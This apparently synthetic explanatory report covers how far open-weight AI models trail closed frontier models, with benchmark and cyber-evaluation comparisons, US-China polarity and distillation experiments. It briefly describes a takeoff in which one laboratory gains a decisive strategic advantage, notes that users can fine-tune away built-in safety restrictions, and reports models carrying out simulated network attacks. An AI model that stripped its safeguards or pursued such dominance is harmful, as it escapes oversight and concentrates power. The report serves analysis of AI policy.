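# Open-weight AI models and the number of leaders in the AI race between the United States and China

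## Open weights, poles and the prediction of a single leader

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can download and run it. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service, if at all. As of December 2026, the most capable models sold to the public are closed and come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and they reach the closed models' benchmark scores some months later.

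Those months matter because of a long-standing prediction in AI forecasting that a single developer will one day get so far ahead that nobody can catch up. The free release of models nearly as good as the best seems to be evidence against this. Whether it is depends on what others gain by downloading a model, and on whether the competitors are countries or companies.

### What a download contains

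*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a policy paper from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, separates a model into its training data, the code for its architecture, and its weights. The architecture is a fixed sequence of calculations that turns an input text into an output. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers in those calculations, and the largest models have trillions of them. Training starts with weights that produce nonsense and adjusts them gradually, using huge quantities of text and later graded tasks. Training is the expensive part, and a person who downloads the finished weights doesn't have to pay for it.

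A customer of a closed model sends each request to the developer's computers, where the developer can read or filter it. The developer can also close the account, raise the price or retire the model. Several of the safeguards listed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by experts from many countries, depend on the developer handling the requests. These include content filters and monitors that detect malicious users so that the developer can end their service. With a downloaded model, requests can stay on the user's machines, where the developer does not see them, and the model keeps working whatever happens to the company that made it.

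Anyone who has a model's weights can also fine-tune it, which means giving it a relatively small amount of extra training on new data to produce a derivative model. Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool, built its Composer model this way from a large Chinese one, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*. Özcan and colleagues note that users can also fine-tune away a model's built-in restrictions at minimal cost, and that well-meaning users sometimes weaken those restrictions by accident while tuning for something else. A developer who regrets a release cannot recall the copies that others have already downloaded.

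Someone who has a model's weights still needs hardware that can run it. *Introducing Muse Spark Open* (Meta, 2026) describes running an 816-billion-parameter model on two linked Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte per parameter its weights alone need 2.8 terabytes of memory. Few individuals own a machine with that much memory, so most users of the largest open models will pay hosting companies to run them. Those companies can see users' requests, but users can choose which company to use.

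### Open weights and open source

Most open-weight models are not open source, though people often call them that. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines an open source model as one with a licence that lets anyone use, study, modify and share it for any purpose. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, sets a stricter standard, which requires the training data and code as well as the weights so that others can replicate the model. OLMo, a model family that Lambert helped to build, meets that standard, but the well-known releases do not. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases with the definition from the Open Source Initiative, the body that oversees the term in software. None came with the account of its training data that the definition requires.

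Licences vary too. DeepSeek publishes under the MIT licence, which permits nearly anything, and Alibaba has used the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 for its Qwen models. Moonshot and Meta wrote their own licences for Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open. According to Lambert, a company that sells access to either model needs a separate agreement once its revenue passes $20 million. Courts have hardly tested such clauses, and it is doubtful that they could be enforced against a distant user. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users used Meta's models although the licence forbade it.

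The missing data and code matter more than the licence in determining who can lead. Someone who downloads the model can use and extend it but cannot rebuild it from scratch, and so does not automatically gain the means to train its successor. Some know-how is shared along with the weights, however. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that Moonshot published a technical report on Kimi K3 and parts of the software it runs on.

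### From Llama to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Meta released the first of its Llama models in February 2023, Llama 2 in July 2023, Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 3.1, which included a version with 405 billion parameters, in July 2024. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, writes that the Llama models gave outside developers strong models to build on and gave Meta influence, while rivals earned more by selling access to closed models. The French company Mistral began publishing weights in September 2023.

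The lead among open models then moved to China. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. R1 works through a problem at length before answering, and it was comparable to a closed model that OpenAI announced at about the same time. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 fell short of expectations, and Alibaba released the Qwen3 family. By the end of that year, according to Interconnects, Qwen had replaced Llama as the default open model. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, counts more than 100,000 Qwen derivatives as of March 2026. OpenAI published two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025. Meta moved away from open weights in April 2026 with Muse Spark, which The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* identifies as the company's first model without them.

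Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights later that month. Within a day of the announcement, the model had displaced Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at the top of a leaderboard for website code, a first for a Chinese model according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Meta returned to open releases in August with Muse Glimmer, a set of small models, and released Muse Spark Open in October. On 4 November Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as Kimi K3 with much more late-stage training. On 1 December Amazon released Ergo (Amazon, 2026), now the strongest American open-weight model. In Amazon's own comparison of open models, Ergo came first on the company's three private tests and on one of nine public benchmarks, while Kimi K3.1 Pro came first on the other eight.

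### Frontier, lag and gap

The frontier is the highest capability any model has reached by a given date. Outsiders can test only released models, so they measure the public frontier, and the true frontier may be higher.

Distance from the frontier has two measures, which are easy to confuse. The lag is the time between the frontier reaching some level and the follower reaching it. The capability gap is the difference between leader and follower on the same day, in test points or another unit of progress. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives figures for both, using an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, a gap of 31 points. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached Kimi's level 93 days before, so the lag was 93 days. When Moonshot published Kimi's weights,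 29 days before 3 December, the lag was 64 days. It grew even though Kimi had not got worse, because a lag measured against today's date grows by a day every day until a follower releases a better model.

A steady lag in months does not prove that a follower is keeping up, because the gap in points can still widen. If the frontier rises by 10 points a month and a follower stays three months behind, the gap is 30 points. If progress triples to 30 points a month and the lag stays at three months, the gap becomes 90. The gap also depends heavily on the test. In Amazon's table, Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Fable 5.2 by 77.9 to 75.2 on one public coding benchmark but loses by 13.1 to 72.6 on Amazon's private set of very long tasks.

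Followers can catch up more cheaply through distillation than by repeating the leader's research. A developer puts many questions to a strong model, collects the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. Nolan reports that Meta made Muse Glimmer from its larger Muse Spark in this way. The method needs only the strong model's outputs, so a rival can in principle apply it to a closed model by buying access to the service. A developer that copies or builds on a leader's results soon after they appear is called a fast follower.

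### Poles among states and among companies

Scholars of international relations use "polarity" to mean the number of centres of power among states. A unipolar system has one, a bipolar system two, and a multipolar system three or more. The usual example of bipolarity is the Cold War, with the United States and the Soviet Union, and the usual example of unipolarity is the 1990s, with the United States alone. In AI, a pole is a state or a developer that can compete at the frontier with its own resources.

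The common view is that two states lead in AI, the United States and China. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, calls the AI world bipolar and counts forty notable models from the United States in 2024, fifteen from China and three from Europe. The number of poles depends largely on how strong a state must be to qualify as one. Segal also puts the American share of the world's AI computing clusters at about 75 percent in May 2025 and China's at 15 percent, and a reader who considers computing power decisive could conclude that there is only one pole, with China a distant second. Segal doubts that the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea will get the multipolar order they hope for, in which each holds an advantage in some part of the industry, such as chips, energy or talent.

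The race is bipolar by country but multipolar by company. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) compares Moonshot's model, released in October 2026, with its rivals on another Artificial Analysis index. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 58 points, Kimi 55, and the best models from OpenAI and Google 53 each, which put three American companies and one Chinese company within five points of one another. Moonshot also has competitors in China. Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* names DeepSeek, MiniMax and the delivery company Meituan among the Chinese developers of very large models.

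A high score is not enough to make a company a pole, because the definition also requires it to have its own resources. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights let other firms serve the customers that Moonshot could not. This is a sensible way to spread a model, but it also suggests that Moonshot has less hardware than its test results would imply.

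A company's lead does not automatically pass to its government. Segal describes the Chinese Communist Party as firmly in command of the country's technology firms. In the United States, by contrast, the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons and designated it a supply chain risk while American forces were using its Claude model in operations in Iran. One country could be the only pole among states and still have three or four companies of similar strength. If one company pulled ahead of all the others, its home state would gain only what it could direct or persuade that company to share.

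### Two expectations

The single-leader prediction starts from the observation that AI can do AI research. Once models can write the code, run the experiments and propose the next ideas, the developer with the best model also has the best researchers, and uses them to build a better model, which does research faster still. A takeoff is a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that progress runs far faster than before. If one laboratory gets there three months before its nearest rival and its research then runs at ten times the old pace, it will have made thirty months of progress at the old rate by the time the rival reaches the same point, and it will still be accelerating. At some stage it may hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to prevail over all its rivals together, whatever they do. The scenario *AI 2027*, from April 2025, describes such a takeoff at one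 American company. Segal applies the reasoning to states, arguing that the middle powers will never catch up if models can rapidly improve themselves and building them still takes colossal amounts of power and capital.

The opposing view is that knowledge spreads too quickly for any developer to remain the sole leader. Each open release gives every developer a free starting point a few months behind the best models. Distillation transfers some of the capabilities of closed models, and published papers and departing employees spread much of the rest. On this view, a leader pays for each advance and its followers soon get most of the benefit, so several developers remain close together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda by AI scientists from several countries, estimates that open-weight models lag by only several months. It lists the decentralisation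 of power among their benefits, but warns that some models could concentrate a great deal of power if their developers kept the weights closed. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in an August 2026 essay that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. Meta had an interest in making this argument because, as Nolan points out, its recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic.

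A lag of three months is consistent with either expectation. The two differ on how much progress a leader can make in that time and whether followers can still copy it. A follower whose own research speeds up soon after the leader's may remain competitive. Distillation, however, requires the stronger model's answers, and rivals could not get them from a laboratory that kept its best system for internal research. The supply of open weights also depends on developers' choices. Meta withheld the weights of its best model in April 2026 and published a version of it six months later, and Moonshot or Alibaba could change course just as quickly.

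## Benchmark measurements of how far open models trail

Estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models between five weeks and ten months behind the closed frontier, and two estimates for the same model can differ by half a year. For example, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) puts DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, 2.2 months behind, while the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) puts it about eight months behind. Both matched the model to a closed one of similar ability and compared release dates, but their results differ mostly because they used different tests.

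### From a score to a number of months

Testers compute an open model's lag by finding the earliest closed model that scored at least as high and counting the time between the two release dates. In yaroslavvb's notation, the lag is D − T, where D is the open model's release date and T is the closed model's.

The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, for example, on 16 June 2026. It scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines a set of hard benchmarks into one score out of 100. The first closed model to score at least 51 was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released 103 days earlier on 5 March, so the lag was 3.4 months. The best closed model in mid-June, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, which was 9 points more than GLM-5.2. The 3.4-month lag doesn't measure how long it would take to close that 9-point gap.

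Because models come out weeks apart, an open model's score usually falls between those of two closed models. Measuring the lag from the higher-scoring model's release slightly underestimates it, while measuring from the lower-scoring model's release slightly overestimates it. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) gives both figures for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026. On an index from the research institute Epoch AI, Kimi K3 scored between GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, so it was between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind.

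The result also depends on which day counts as the open model's release. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 but did not publish the weights until 4 November. Raschka counts from the November date, which is the right one for determining when anybody could run the model. The October date is better for measuring how far Moonshot trails Anthropic as a developer, and the day Moonshot finished training would be better still.

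### Looking backward and looking forward

These are all backward-looking lags, meaning the age of the closed model that an open one has just matched. The forward-looking lag is the time open models will need to match today's best closed models. Anyone preparing for the day when today's best capabilities are free to download needs the forward-looking figure, which can only be forecast until that day comes.

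If both sides improve at steady rates, the backward-looking lag is the capability gap divided by the leader's rate of progress, and the forward-looking lag is the same gap divided by the follower's rate. For example, if open models are 8 points behind a leader that gains 24 points a year, their backward-looking lag is four months. If they gain 16 points a year, their forward-looking lag is six months, the time they need to reach the leader's present score. The two measures differ most just after the leader makes a big jump. A follower level with the previous week's frontier is then only a week behind by the backward-looking measure, however large the jump was.

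The leader made such a jump in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected cyber defenders. scaling01 estimated the model's score on Epoch's index at 161, against about 155.5 for Kimi K3, by converting a figure that Anthropic had published on its own version of the scale. A straight line through the best Chinese models reaches 161 on 7 March 2027, eleven months after Mythos Preview. A line through Moonshot's models alone reaches it on 23 December 2026, after 8.6 months. Both projected lags are longer than Kimi K3's backward-looking lag of about five months.

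Raschka's figures allow an early check on that forecast, though on a different index. Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 estimates scored about the same as Mythos Preview, came out on 9 June. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5, and its weights came out on 4 November. An open model therefore took at most 148 days to pass Fable 5, or just under seven months counting from Mythos Preview. That is faster than either of scaling01's lines, but it may only mean that the index Raschka used rates Moonshot's models more favorably than Epoch's does.

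Optimists about open models have also relied too much on linear extrapolation. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extrapolated the falling lag on the Artificial Analysis index and predicted that it would reach zero on the date in the title. On that day, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind.

### Averages across many benchmarks

Epoch AI has measured the average lag twice with its Epoch Capabilities Index. To build the index, Epoch fits a statistical model to scores from many benchmarks. It estimates one number for each AI model's capability and two for each benchmark, which describe its difficulty and how sharply its scores rise with capability. Epoch uses the values that best reproduce the observed scores, so two AI models can be placed on the same scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

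The October 2025 study covered models released since January 2023 and gave a headline lag of three months. The calculated average was 3.5 months (90 percent confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3), with an average gap of 7 points (interval 0 to 14), but the lag varied widely over the period. In the summer of 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September.

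In May 2026 Epoch AI published a new estimate that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points so far that year. This time, for each day, it took the best open model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To judge significance, it randomly resampled the benchmark scores, fitted the index to each resample, and treated the open model as level if it won in at least 5 percent of them. Under this generous rule, an open model that is probably weaker can still count as having caught up. When Epoch required the open model's own score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. The data support both figures, but six months is the better measure of when open models have really matched a closed one.

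The rise in the estimated lag from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind. The two studies calculated the lag differently. The October study averaged over capability levels across almost three years, while the May study averaged over days across five months. Four months is also well inside the October study's interval. Mozilla puts the gap on Epoch's index at only five points on 1 September, after the release of Kimi K3.

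Mozilla also measured the lag by the length of tasks that models can do. The evaluator METR defines a task's length as the time it takes a person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla's fit to METR's data gives a lag of about 4.4 months. Closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, so this lag means they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)). Open models' task length doubles faster, every 3.9 months, which would shrink the lag if it continued.

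Comparisons between the United States and China give similar figures to comparisons between open and closed models, because the best Chinese models are mostly open and the best American ones are closed. On Epoch's index, scaling01 fitted lines to each country's best models and estimated that China is 6.1 months behind. American open models trail by more than Chinese ones. Raschka estimates that Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind at its release, compared with 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The measured lag of open models in 2026 therefore depends on a few Chinese companies, and it would change if they stopped publishing weights.

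The measured lag can depend more on the choice of index than on the choice of model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, about a quarter of its lag on Epoch's index. According to scaling01, agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, and Moonshot's models are strong at both. In Epoch's early results on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. The Artificial Analysis index may well be the better guide to everyday usefulness, but Epoch's has an advantage as a measure of general capability because nobody sets its weights by hand.

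### Eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, ran DeepSeek V4 Pro and three American models on nine benchmarks. It chose two of the benchmarks, PortBench and the "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI-2, because developers were unlikely to have trained on the questions. CAISI built PortBench and does not publish it, and the ARC Prize Foundation shows the semi-private questions to only a few outsiders.

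| Benchmark | Task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 97% | 100% |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 99% |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and research science | 74% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in public software | 74% | 81% |
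| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 44% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Security puzzles | 32% | 71% |

Both models score so close to full marks in mathematics that the tests are of little use for comparing them. GPT-5.5 leads by more than 30 points on the last three benchmarks.

CAISI combined the results into one score per model using item response theory, a method from educational testing that rates students and exam questions together. Each AI model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)), so it succeeds half the time when ability equals difficulty. CAISI then scaled the scores so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260.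 GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

On this scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. In DeepSeek's technical report, which used benchmarks that DeepSeek selected, the model appeared about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old.

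### Objections to CAISI's method

A government that wanted to play down Chinese models could pick tests on which they do badly. CAISI says it committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing any results, which rules out picking tests afterwards, but the mix of benchmarks still affects the overall result. CAISI gave each of five fields equal weight, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only test of abstract reasoning among the nine benchmarks, so it may have carried up to a fifth of the total weight.

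The agency's next report suggests that the mix of tests has some effect on the measured gap. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) omits ARC-AGI-2 and adds a test of building software exploits. It rates GLM-5.2 as similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months old when GLM-5.2 came out. Z.ai may have closed some of the gap, but part of the fall from eight months to six could come from the change of tests.

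Outsiders cannot check a score on a secret test such as PortBench, but publishing the test would let developers train on it. CAISI's evidence also includes a public test, CTF-Archive-Diamond, which shows the widest gap of the nine benchmarks.

Testers may also run unfamiliar models badly. A faulty installation can lower an open model's scores without anyone noticing, and testers who want to keep their questions private often rent open models from outside hosting companies whose quality varies. CAISI avoids this by running the weights on its own servers with the developer's recommended settings, and it checks the installation by reproducing some of the developer's published scores. The choice of prompt can still affect results. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, and the scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it.

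CAISI also caps how much text a model may produce on a task, at the same level for every model, so a model that reasons at great length can reach the cap before finishing. Evidence from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests that the cap does not determine how open models compare with closed ones, at least on cyber skills. AISI repeated its own comparison with a cap twenty times as high and a larger set of tasks, and each open model still matched the same closed models as before.

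The main weakness of the eight-month figure is that it rests on a single ability value for each model. CAISI defends this formula as simple and good at predicting scores. But DeepSeek V4 Pro was level with the frontier on one mathematics test and far behind on agent work, and "eight months" describes neither result. The figure is a fair average of CAISI's five fields, but the table's separate rows are more useful to readers interested in only one field.

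### Cyber skills

Offensive cyber skills have been tested more carefully than most, because governments want to know how long defenders have before attackers can download models as capable as today's best. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in internal tests of open models from January to September 2025.

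The institute used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 separate tasks, with five attempts at each, ranging from tasks a data analyst might manage to tasks that need an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The second was a simulated company network, where a model must carry out a long attack by itself. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier even when it was new.

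The lag was longer on the long task than on the short ones. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few networks for the long task and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks security knowledge or because it loses track of a long plan. AISI also says it probably underestimates the open models slightly, since it made no special effort to get their best performance.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 separately that month and also rated its cyber skills as similar to those of Opus 4.6. Although the two institutes work together, they used different tasks, so their agreement makes the four-month figure for short tasks fairly reliable.

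Kimi K3 came third on the general Artificial Analysis index, behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found its cyber skills well behind those of the best American models. It scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the American models.

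These results are imprecise. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before its weights were released and could run only a few evaluations. Its overall cyber rating is based only on ExploitBench, whose 41 tasks all involve one component of the Chrome browser. This evidence shows that Kimi K3 was behind, but any estimate of the lag in months would have a very wide margin of error. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2, the previous best open model, on both tests.

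Researchers reached different figures for how far Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, trailed, partly because they asked different questions. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared scores on a cyber version of Epoch's index in October 2026 and found that GLM-5.3 was level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, asked whether the model could build a sophisticated attack from start to finish without help. They reported that Mythos Preview became the first model able to do this in April, and that GLM-5.3 could do it within five months. A model can pass such a threshold and still score lower overall than the first model to pass it. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai.

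In July AISI cautioned that its result did not show whether open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. By December open models had repeated much of that jump. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that on three new and better-defended networks, Moonshot's model matched Anthropic's, which was released in June. Neither model finished the hardest network. The institute concludes that the gap has "broadly held".

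### Public tests and private tests

Much of the disagreement disappears when public and private benchmarks are separated. Analysts who examined 17 benchmarks in the first half of 2026 measured how long after a closed model an open model first reached each score level, usually in steps of five percentage points. Open models trailed by four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on the eight private ones. CAISI's estimate of eight months, which came from a mix of public and private tests, looks consistent with these results.

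The most likely reason is that developers of open models train harder for the public tests. This may be accidental, when benchmark questions end up in the training data, or deliberate, when developers train on similar tasks. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that Chinese open-weight developers focus slightly more on benchmark scores than comparable American companies do. In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark calls Kimi K3 brittle and suspects that Moonshot tuned it to the benchmarks, somewhat weakening its general ability. Distillation could produce the same uneven results, since a model trained on another model's answers learns best the material that the questions covered.

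Testing models on skills that few developers train for gives a rough check on the size of the gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test of whether AI models can reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Open models trailed by about seven months on this test, which is between the public and private figures.

Private tests are also biased, partly in favour of closed models. For example, OpenAI had access to many of FrontierMath's questions. If that raised its scores, closed models seemed to reach each level earlier than they really did, which made the measured lag too long. Private tests also tend to cover reasoning more than public ones do, so some of the difference in lag may come from the subject matter. Tuning to benchmarks therefore may not explain all of the extra four months, though it very likely explains some of it.

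The measured gap also depends on the age of the test. On old tests, both sides eventually score near the maximum and the gap disappears, while tests created after the trailing model's release may cover skills that nobody was working on at the time. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* therefore compares models on benchmarks from their own period. By that measure, DeepSeek V3 nearly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, with 94.1 points against 95.5. But on the current Artificial Analysis index, which consists of benchmarks that are hard for today's models, yaroslavvb finds DeepSeek V3 9.8 months behind, the longest lag of any leading open model.

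Measurements of DeepSeek R1's lag also differ. Raschka puts it 130 days behind at its release in January 2025. On the tasks in *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, neither R1 nor later Chinese models had caught up with OpenAI's o1 eleven months after the first version of o1 was released.

Studies also disagree about whether open models' lag behind closed models has grown or shrunk since 2024, and no trend appears on every kind of test. AISI found a shorter lag in 2026 than in 2025, and yaroslavvb found that it has been shrinking since the end of 2024. The comparison of 17 benchmarks found that the lag had grown since R1 on both public and private tests. Interconnects finds it surprising that closed models did not pull further ahead, given how much more computing power their developers have.

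### Models that outsiders cannot test

All of these studies measure the lag behind the public frontier, so the true lag is probably longer. Epoch AI says its own estimate may be too low for this reason and because open models do worse on private benchmarks.

The error from measuring the lag by release dates depends on how long laboratories wait to release finished models. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but the public only heard of it on 7 April, so a lag measured from the announcement would be six weeks too short. Followers also finish their models before releasing them, so in a race between developers, the error is only the difference between the two delays. American companies test for safety more thoroughly before release, which scaling01 guesses could add a month to the true lag.

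A hidden model that is much better than anything the follower has affects the capability gap and the forward-looking lag, but not the backward-looking lag. Adding Mythos Preview to the comparison did not change scaling01's figure, for example, because Kimi K3 was far less capable than Mythos Preview. Most published estimates leave out the capability gap, the forward-looking lag, or both.

When a leading laboratory waits longer than usual to release its best model, open models seem to catch up even if nothing has changed inside the laboratories. In July 2026, scaling01 suspected that this explained part of Kimi K3's success, and presumed that Anthropic had already finished Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and it took Moonshot until November to publish the weights of a model that matched it.

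## Experiments on what a release passes on

A developer that matches the frontier a few months late has rarely repeated all of the leader's work, because other developers' published models and papers supply part of it. This can happen in five ways, each leaving the developer with different costs.

| Route | What the release supplies | What the receiving developer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | Everything the model can do | Hardware, or a hosting company's fees |
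| Training it further | A finished model to start from | Data for the new task, engineers, some computing power |
| Distilling from it | Answers for another model to imitate | The other model, well-chosen questions, computing power |
| Copying its architecture and recipe | Designs and methods that worked | Training data and a full training run |
| Reinforcement learning on it | A base that already solves some problems | Tasks with checkable answers, a great deal of computing power |

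Running a model is the simplest option, but it gives the user nothing its developer didn't already have. Training it further takes more work, especially with the largest models. In *Open models recap*, a July 2026 podcast, Lambert and Brand estimate that just loading Kimi K3 takes a whole server of Nvidia's B300 chips. They expect outsiders to need a lot of engineering before they can train it further.

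A published recipe saves other developers research costs. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), for example, describes two methods that DeepSeek tried and dropped, so others can skip those experiments or at least start further along. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) observes that many Chinese laboratories build on their peers' innovations, and thinks American companies have no good response if this takes off.

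### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

The R1 paper also contains the best-known experiment on distillation. DeepSeek had R1, the teacher, produce about 800,000 answers, then fine-tuned six smaller open models, the students, to imitate those answers. The students came from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, and DeepSeek gave them no other training.

The experiment needed little data. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the amount at around 4 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. DeepSeek had trained R1's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 3,700 times as many. The smaller figure excludes the students' original training, which Alibaba and Meta had already paid for.

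The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved on a single attempt. AIME is a hard mathematics competition, MATH-500 is a set of easier mathematics problems, GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama student, 70 billion parameters | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
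| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o (no distillation from R1) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

How much a small student loses depends on the test. The 1.5-billion-parameter student kept 86 percent of R1's score on the easier mathematics test but only 36 percent on AIME. On GPQA it got 33.8 percent, where guessing among the four options would get 25 percent. It scored far above GPT-4o in mathematics but below it in science and programming. Small students seem able to learn how to work through a problem, but they have less room for facts and fail more often on hard problems. Epoch AI would be "pretty surprised" if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of abilities.

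The 32-billion-parameter student needs about a twentieth of R1's memory but does almost as much calculation per token, because R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The 7-billion-parameter student does about a fifth as much calculation as R1, and it scored 24 points lower on AIME. The starting model matters as well as the size, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama student did slightly worse on AIME than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student.

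### Practice instead of imitation

DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could learn as much by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. R1's version has the model write 16 answers to each question. A program checks them and gives each one a reward r, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training then calculates each answer's advantage:

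A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the question. The base model therefore has to solve some of the problems before it can improve by practising on them, which is why a strong open-weight base is so valuable to another developer.

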